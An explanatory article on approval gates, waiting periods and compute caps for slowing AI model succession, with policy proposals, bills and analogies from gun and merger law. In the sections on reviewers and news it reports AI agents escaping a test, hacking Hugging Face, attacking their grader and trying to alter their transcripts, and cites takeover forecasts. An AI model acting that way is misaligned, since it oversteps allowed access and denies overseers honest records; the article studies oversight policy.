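# Mandatory Approval Gates as a Brake on AI Model Succession

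## What an approval gate between AI models is, and who proposes one

An approval gate is a point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that a company may not pass until a named person or body approves. The gates under debate in late 2026 stand between one AI model and the next. They would require human approval before a company releases a new model, uses it to develop a successor, or begins the next training run.

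People using ordinary software tools used to do the work of model succession, the replacement of one AI model by a more capable one. By 2026, the model due for replacement was doing a growing share of that work, which explains most of the interest in approval gates as a brake on succession.

### How one model helps build the next

Companies train large AI models in stages. In pretraining, which can use thousands of chips for months, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Both stages also require a lot of supporting work, such as writing code to filter the data, speeding up the arithmetic on the chips, and testing new training methods on small models to decide which to try on large ones. A model that can program and run experiments can do much of this work for its own successor.

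Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has for years given some of these tasks to AI models. In a November 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions making arithmetic on the company's chips more efficient and writing code to filter data, and calls such uses mundane. Häggström (2026) quotes the essay at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

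METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). A few weeks before the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Google DeepMind, a rival, credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

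In this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), companies use AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The November essay, its sequel, treated RSI as a matter of degree, ranging from harmless cases, such as code for filtering data, to "full RSI", in which models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

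### Three places to put a gate

A gate before public release keeps a new model away from customers, including criminals. Anthropic recently imposed this kind of pause on itself. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. However, a release gate does not affect the loop, because the company can keep using the unreleased model in its own laboratories.

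Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, including for AI research, before or without public release. A gate at this stage keeps the new model from working on its successor, while research continues with the cleared model, meaning the newest one that has passed the gate. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

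The remaining place for a gate is before the next training run. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A gate at this point delays the creation of a more capable model, though staff and existing models can use the time to prepare a better run.

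These positions are easy to confuse. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, whereas Constantin and Lotz describe a delay to the start of pretraining. The difference matters because a company could observe a strict gate at one of the three positions and move at full speed through the other two. In all of these cases, Anthropic controlled the gate itself and could have decided otherwise.

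### Waiting periods, review deadlines and defaults

How much a gate delays a model depends on rules that have little to do with the quality of the review. A waiting period is a fixed minimum time a company must wait before putting a new model to a given use, whatever reviewers think of it. A review deadline is the maximum time the reviewer has to decide. The default determines whether the model goes ahead or stays blocked if the reviewer doesn't respond.

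A hypothetical company, Larkfield, finishes training a model on 1 March and wants to use it for AI research. The law sets a 60-day waiting period, which ends on 30 April, and a 90-day review deadline, which falls on 30 May. When Larkfield may start depends on the reviewer and the default.

| What the reviewer does | Default: model goes ahead | Default: model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes on 11 March | 30 April | 30 April |
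| Says yes on 15 May | 15 May | 15 May |
| Says nothing | 30 May | No start until someone says yes |
| Says no | No start | No start |

The arithmetic behind the table uses the waiting period *W*, the review deadline *D* and the day of approval *A*, all in days after training ends. If the default is to go ahead and the reviewer never refuses, the model starts work on day max(*W*, min(*A*, *D*)). If the default is to stay blocked, the model starts on day max(*W*, *A*), or never starts if approval never comes.

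Two laws could both require "review before deployment" and still differ greatly in practice, depending on their waiting periods and defaults. A waiting period matters when the reviewer is quick. Without one, Larkfield's hasty approval of 11 March would add ten days instead of sixty. The default matters when the reviewer never responds. If it were go-ahead instead of blocked, an overworked reviewer who never opened the file would no longer hold up deployment after 90 days.

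### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It outlines a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company and have roughly an employee's access to its systems. The essay rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

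The proposed speed limit is a waiting period. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes its terms. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The law would start with that range, but a qualified agency would have discretion to increase it substantially.

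The restriction covers only capability research, not safety or security work, so a company could use the new model for alignment research, or to look for flaws in the company's own defences, from the first day. Someone would have to enforce the boundary between the two kinds of work, since a better method for training honest models may well be a better method for training models generally. Someone would also have to interpret the word "significantly" to separate new models that must wait from modest updates that need not.

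Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. As their title indicates, they expect the wait to delay artificial superintelligence by about four months. There is some dispute over when the waiting period should start. Dwarkesh Patel argues for the day of public release in a video essay that AdamYedidia (2026) summarises in *Dwarkesh on public model release*.

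A waiting period is not strictly an approval gate, because the model is put to use after 60 or 90 days without anyone having to approve it. A separate part of Amodei's plan would let the government block commercial releases, internal deployments and training runs that present an unacceptable risk, subject to a well-defined administrative process. Under the two measures together, a model goes ahead after the wait unless the government blocks it.

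Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. During that time after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and says the company may extend the wait. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with competitors. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop outright, objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

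Lifland is more favorable to the idea. The AI Futures Project had already written about this kind of rule under the name "deployment lags," which would restrict AI research to models of at least a given age, or to models no more capable than those. It wants a longer wait, and it has more confidence than Amodei in a compute cap, which limits the share of its computing power a company may use to make models more capable. Amodei is open to limits on computing power but, as Johnson reports, is more enthusiastic about holding back training and deployment until safeguards catch up, because that rewards companies for building safer technology.

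### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

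The proposals differ a good deal in what a company would need before going ahead with a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. As described, it would let a company go ahead unless the government stepped in.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. The Act would reverse the default by creating a full licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. It too relies on independent verification organisations. The licensing requirement is a clear example of an approval gate, applied at public release.

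The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as, in effect, allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

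Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a company on a fast schedule could have developed several models. However, the Commerce Secretary would get an emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs wrote in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that this power would apply only to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

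Something like a release gate already exists without a statute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an administration framework that works in practice as a licensing system. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The MONITOR Act would, in effect, put this arrangement into law.

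### Why the reviewer may understand little

In all of these schemes, a company's managers, an embedded evaluator, a verification organisation or a government official must judge whether a model is safe to sell, or safe to use in developing its successor. It is doubtful that anyone can yet judge this well.

Amodei warned in September that unchecked recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. Relying on test results is not safe either. In an incident this year involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. Amodei cites the incident as a main reason for slowing down. There is also no agreed standard to apply. Lifland supports a government power to block models but expects contested judgement calls whenever officials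 use it, given the current state of the science of risk assessment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a rough measure of how hard such judgements are. It tested how often AI models picked the better proposal, as labelled by experts, in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models then available, scored below it.

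The evidence is indirect, because choosing between research proposals differs from clearing a finished model. Both tasks do require forecasting what will make AI safer, without known correct answers to check against. The human figure may also overstate how accurate people are, because it measures agreement with experts, who can agree and still be wrong. The November results count against handing the review to an AI assistant, although the volume of material makes that tempting.

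Reviewers at an approval gate probably know something about the models they review, and a few will know a lot. But an argument for gates that depends on good reviewers is only as strong as the reviewers, and the proposals of late 2026 would have reviewers start work before anyone has shown that they can do the job. A harder test is to assume that their approval carries no information about the model and ask whether the gate would still be useful.

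## The case for a gate even when reviewers understand little

A gate could do some good even if its reviewer would approve a dangerous model as readily as a safe one, because three of its effects don't depend on the reviewer understanding the model. It slows the succession of models. It allows more time for incidents and outside research to come to light before the decision. It also gives developers and governments a date, known in advance, to coordinate around.

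### Slowing, news and coordination

Holding a new model back from work on its successor delays every model after it, but the delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers far more to study, and he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

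Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The paper's main scenario relies on forecasters' judgements. In that scenario, a laboratory that put all of its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the monthly chance of a catastrophe. At that rate, a two-month wait would cut the monthly chance by about 38%. A gate that only holds back the newest model would achieve much less, because most of the computing power would not move to safety research.

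Slowing is probably most valuable where AI cannot speed up the defence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

The effect of news is easiest to see in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 of its agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. If a model had been waiting for approval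 at the time, its reviewer would have seen the same news as Amodei.

Coordination takes time too. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI progress compressed years of advances into months, governments and companies would have less time to agree to slow or forgo particular capabilities. Because events would outpace ordinary policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A gate could be one such measure. Each company would know that its rivals' newest models had to stop at the same point, and roughly when. Amodei says some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, and a gate written into law might ease that problem. Whether rivals would comply is a separate question with its own evidence.

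### What news is worth

The benefit from news depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious hidden fault when its training ends, and *q*(*w*) the chance that the fault shows within a wait of *w* days, whether through an incident, a test or someone else's research. Let *a* be the chance that the gate then stops the model when the developer alone would not have, and *L* the loss avoided. The expected benefit for each model is

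*p* × *q*(*w*) × *a* × *L*

With invented values of *p* = 5%, *q* = 63% and *a* = 50%, the product is 0.05 × 0.63 × 0.5, or about 1.6% of *L*. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If *L* were $200 billion, the benefit from news would be about $3 billion per model. This figure leaves out the costs of false alarms and of delaying the 95% of models that have no such fault.

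A skilled reviewer would raise *q* by finding faults that nobody else had found, but the case for a gate with unskilled reviewers requires only that *q* is well above zero without their help.

If faults come to light at a steady rate, taking 60 days on average, then *q*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*w*/60), which gives 63% for a 60-day wait. The real curve could look quite different, but this one shows how the wait and the decision interact.

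| Wait | Chance the fault shows, *q*(*w*) | Benefit if *a* = 10% | Benefit if *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | 0.1% of *L* | 0.5% of *L* |
| 60 days | 63% | 0.3% of *L* | 1.6% of *L* |
| 90 days | 78% | 0.4% of *L* | 1.9% of *L* |
| 180 days | 95% | 0.5% of *L* | 2.4% of *L* |

On these assumptions, a two-week wait with a 50% chance of stopping a model that has proved faulty is worth about as much as a six-month wait with a 10% chance. Lengthening the wait brings diminishing returns, because most of the faults that will show have already done so, whereas doubling *a* doubles the benefit.

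### What a decision adds to a timer

If *a* = 0, the product is zero however long the wait, and the gate only imposes a delay. The delay is still useful, partly because a conscientious developer can act on news that arrives in the meantime, but the gate cannot stop a developer who wants to go ahead anyway.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a timer in this sense. The commitment, which Häggström quotes in full, doesn't require anyone to decide anything on day 15, and no outsider can extend the wait.

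Requiring a human decision adds the power to extend the wait or refuse deployment. Under a 60-day timer, a model is deployed on day 60 even if bad news arrives on day 59. A reviewer could hold it for another month while somebody investigated.

Using this power well takes less expertise than judging a model in advance, which requires predicting from training and test results what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. A reviewer acting on an incident only has to recognise that something has already gone wrong. A city official who cannot calculate a bridge's load can still close it after pieces fall off. A minister who knows nothing about neural networks can understand that software escaped from a test, broke into another company and tried to alter the record of what it had done. The minister can ask the developer why the new model would not do the same, and withhold approval until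 an independent specialist accepts the answer.

Reviewers still need some knowledge to tell whether an incident at one company has any bearing on another company's model. It can also be hard to see how serious an incident is. Amodei concedes that the OpenAI incident is easy to dismiss, since no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He is alarmed by what he projects a more capable swarm could do, and a layperson has no good way to check that projection. Lay judgement is therefore most useful when an incident is plainly serious and involves a model closely related to the one under review, and least useful when the news is a subtle research result.

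Requiring a decision also makes a named official answerable for it. If the model later causes harm, the official who approved it has to explain what was known that day, which gives them a reason to check the latest news before signing. No one has to give that explanation when a waiting period simply expires. But the same accountability could make an official hurry if complaints about delay are stronger than concerns about safety.

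Lastly, a gate can default to "no". US law on gun purchases has the opposite default. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* describes how a licensed dealer submits the buyer's details for a federal background check and may proceed with the sale if the check is unfinished after three business days. Reviewers who understand little will often be unsure, so the default will decide many of their cases. With a default of "no", the developer has to persuade an unsure reviewer, who would otherwise have to build a case against the model.

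### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Economists worked out the reasoning behind the news argument when studying decisions about wild land. A government that preserves a wilderness can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that this asymmetry gives waiting an extra value if the decision-maker expects to learn more. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

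Suppose a company can put a new model to work on its successor now or one period later. If the model is sound, starting now is worth 100 and starting later is worth 90. There is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden fault, in which case using it in either period causes a loss of 1,000. Starting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than never starting.

If no information will arrive, waiting is a mistake because it lowers the expected value by 9.5, to 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5.

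Now suppose that a fault, if there is one, has a 63% chance of showing during the first period, and that someone will stop the model if the fault shows. The loss then occurs only if the fault stays hidden, so the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.37 × 1,000 = 67. The quasi-option value is the difference between 67 and 35.5, or 31.5. It equals *p* × *q* × *L*, the benefit formula with *a* = 1.

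In this example, the value of waiting also depends on *a*, the chance that anyone acts on the news. If *a* is 50%, waiting is worth 51.25, still better than starting at once. The break-even point is an *a* of about 30%, where the benefit from news just covers the 9.5 lost to delay. Below that, the company would do better to start immediately, even though waiting would bring the same news. The calculation uses plain averages, so it doesn't assume an unusually cautious decision-maker.

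According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. AI development clearly involves uncertainty. Irreversibility is less clear-cut. A company can take a model off its research at any time, but it can't recall stolen weights. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, so withdrawing the original would not remove the fault. Waiting can also permanently lose something, such as a lead over a rival, and the loss from delay in the example would then need to be larger.

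### Speed limits set by a regulator who knows less than the company

In the wilderness case, the same government learns and decides whether to build. An AI regulator is in a weaker position because the company controls the technology and usually knows more about it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study mathematically what a regulator in this position should do when it doesn't know how, or how much, the company learns.

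In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. At each date the company chooses how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale back down. People learn about the technology by doing, as they develop or deploy it further, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Scaling faster can't replace waiting, because some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager than society to take risks, either because it doesn't bear all of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

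The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more elaborate schemes. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. Formally, it picks the levels *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, … that maximise the expected value of

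Σ *β*^(*t*−1) *V*(*μₜ*, *ℓₜ*)

where *V* is the benefit to society in period *t*, *μₜ* is the current belief that the technology is beneficial, and *β* is a discount factor that makes later benefits count for less. The company may do as it likes below the cap and may not exceed it.

Their first theorem is that no other scheme offers a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, however the company learns and however strong its appetite for risk. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat the regulator's own best path, so no scheme can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit never does worse than that path. A company that goes right up to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen, and one that stays below it must either have seen bad news or want to keep its options open in case some arrives. Because the company is keener on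 risk than society, any reason good enough for the company to hold back is good enough for society to want it to.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its policy. Other schemes can offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later have reason to replace them with something better, and a company that foresaw this could adjust its behaviour to influence the new rules. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme with the guarantee that avoids this problem. The results also hold when the extra time lets people reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new institutions, as well as learn more about it.

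This is good support for regulation by someone who knows less than the company, but weaker support for regulation by someone who understands little in general. The regulator in the model starts with sensible beliefs, updates them correctly and can solve a hard optimisation problem, whereas a confused regulator could set the cap almost anywhere. The model also has only one company and assumes perfect enforcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, and they acknowledge that any policy action may still be premature.

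A gate's design affects what people can learn about a model during the wait. If the gate locks the model away completely, users cannot discover anything about it, and new information comes only from tests on older models and incidents elsewhere. Under Amodei's proposed wait, customers and safety researchers could use the model and might find its faults, but they would also be exposed to those faults.

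### Handgun purchases: a wait that works without a reviewer

Many US states have at some time made handgun buyers wait a few days between purchase and delivery. These laws work almost purely as timers, because the delay applies whether or not anyone has doubts about the buyer.

To estimate their effect, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compiled every change to state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states over the same years (difference-in-differences). Their model adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. It also included a term for background checks, to separate the effect of the delay from that of screening buyers.

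Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in a state with an average number of gun deaths. They were also associated with 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but that result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun didn't simply use another weapon.

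States may pass their own laws when violence is already changing, so Luca and colleagues also examined a federal law, the Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides. They attribute the effect to cooling off, because anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass and a delay of a few days can outlast them.

Later research is less favourable. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates that, from the fifth year after a waiting-period law takes effect, gun homicides are 0.99 times what they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. For all gun deaths the ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.04. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* finds limited evidence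 in the literature that waiting periods reduce homicides and somewhat better evidence on suicides, nearly the reverse of the pattern in Luca and colleagues. A small effect on gun deaths seems plausible, but 17% now looks like a high estimate for homicides.

This evidence concerns only one of the three mechanisms, slowing. It suggests that a delay can prevent harm even if nobody learns anything or makes a decision during it. The comparison with AI is limited because a buyer's anger may fade within a week, but a model's hidden fault and the company's commercial reasons to hurry do not fade during a delay. A delay might calm the excitement around a particular launch. Any other benefit has to come from the work people do in the extra time, and the handgun studies provide no evidence about that.

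### Merger notification: a wait with a reviewer

US merger law is closer to a full approval gate. Before 1976, rival companies could merge quietly and hope their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government found out. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in a market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to report mergers above a certain size in advance and wait while the authorities reviewed them.

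In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, which removed the gate for many mergers and kept it for larger ones. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to test the gate's effect. With data from 1994 to 2011, he compared mergers within the same industry with other mergers, both among the newly exempt deals and among the larger deals that companies still had to report.

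| Yearly average | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of mergers still subject to notification | 286 | 250 |
| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

These figures come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018), which also estimates about 324 additional same-industry mergers a year, relative to what the comparison groups would imply. Wollmann reads the increase as a sign that the expectation of scrutiny had deterred companies from certain mergers, and that they went ahead once the scrutiny stopped.

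Stapp accepts that the threshold affected how many companies merged but disputes that the extra mergers did harm. The industry categories are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two firms in the same category may not be rivals. Blocked mergers are also too rare, before and after 2001, to show whether actual enforcement changed. Wollmann himself acknowledged that the findings do not establish which policy is better.

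A later study of kidney dialysis answers part of this objection, because patients use nearby clinics and researchers can therefore identify the local markets. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examined about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only around half of them. Exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, other things equal. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion for $10 million in agency costs. That estimate comes from a model of the industry and omits companies' compliance costs, but the benefits would still exceed the costs even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

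The merger evidence supports the news mechanism, combined with the power to refuse. The authorities had the same legal powers over exempt mergers as over reported ones, but they lacked the information to use those powers before the companies had combined their operations. In the benefit formula, exemption drove *q* close to zero. The formula leaves out the further benefit of deterrence. A developer who expects a refusal might fix a model before submitting it, which would lower *p*.

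Neither set of studies tests coordination. A gun buyer has no reason to care whether other buyers are waiting, and merging companies don't make holding back conditional on others doing the same.

The main difference from AI is that merger reviewers know their subject. They can judge the danger of a merger reasonably well from the companies' combined market share, and in the dialysis data the authorities forced companies to give up clinics in nearly 90% of the reported acquisitions that would have created highly concentrated markets. The filing itself also contained the essential information, whereas the argument for an uninformed AI reviewer relies on news arriving from elsewhere during the wait. It is also doubtful that an AI gate would deter developers in the way merger review deters companies. Companies could predict which mergers the authorities would block and avoid proposing them, but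 without a measure like market share for AI models, developers would find it much harder to predict what a reviewer who understood little would refuse.

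## The case that a gate is too weak a brake

Many people who doubt approval gates accept most of the reasoning for delay but want AI development to slow down more than a gate would slow it. If making advanced AI safe will take years, a rule that holds each model back for two or three months leaves most of the danger in place.

### Years of delay and an international deal

The AI Futures Project called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but rejected one of its main assumptions. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this, since Amodei says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent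 AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international deal.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. US development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China.

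Waiting periods have a modest place in this plan. Lifland finds them promising but wants them longer than 60 to 90 days, which by the project's modelling would postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had suggested a deployment lag of perhaps nine months. It was one of four options that they arranged from the easiest to carry out to the hardest:

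- a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish
- the nine-month lag, as an alternative to the minimum shares
- a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would enforce

### Calls to stop

Häggström compares AI development to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver ought to stop the car, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been fairer. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI, and nothing advances during the waits, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He suspects six is an overestimate.

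This arithmetic is a stronger objection to a 14-day wait than to waiting periods in general. On the same generous assumptions, six waits of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. But Häggström's moral objection doesn't depend on the length of the wait. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. By that principle, Anthropic was right to adopt the 14-day wait but should not have made a longer one depend on its rivals.

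Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary measures. Under this strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race. He thinks the better practices don't make up for this because even the "top" is "woefully inadequate". In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027.

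The same article reports a November interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast is a problem for any wait applied to each model, because a company might develop only a few more models in that time.

Some proposed pauses are not open-ended. In the version Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, one company stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes training if no one else pauses. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He and Christiano therefore disagree partly about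 how much evidence a company should need before it stops.

### Capping computing power

The main alternative to a gate is a cap on the compute used for capability research. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers, do safety research and detect misuse.

All computing work that improves capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This would include running experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI models inside the company for any of these purposes. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define the category precisely and that it has many edge cases.

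A fuller version, which Dean and Larsen (2026) published under the same title, describes how an auditor could check compliance:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, for how long, and with what code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, because chips differ in power, and classifies each job with a mixture of AI and human review.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.
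4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay takeoff by about a year. Takeoff is the period of accelerating AI-driven research between automated coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

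Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect a cap to work. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but they need computing power to run the tests. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, after allowing for the extra computing power that a company would buy to keep faster researchers supplied. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher:

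speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting capability research from 64% of computing power to 15% leaves it with 23% of its former computing power. If labour stayed the same, the formula gives 0.23^0.45, or about 52% of the former speed. But AI researchers run on the same chips, so a cap would also reduce labour. If labour fell in the same proportion, speed would drop to 23%. A cap's initial effect probably lies between these figures, because the human researchers would remain. Holding back a new model reduces only labour. If relying on the older model left the company with half as much effective labour, speed would drop to 0.5^0.55, or 68%.

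But a cap expressed as a share of a company's computing power loosens as the total grows. If the total doubled every year, 15% of it would exceed 64% of today's total after little more than two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests an absolute limit instead, such as 10% of what the company was spending on computing at the end of 2026.

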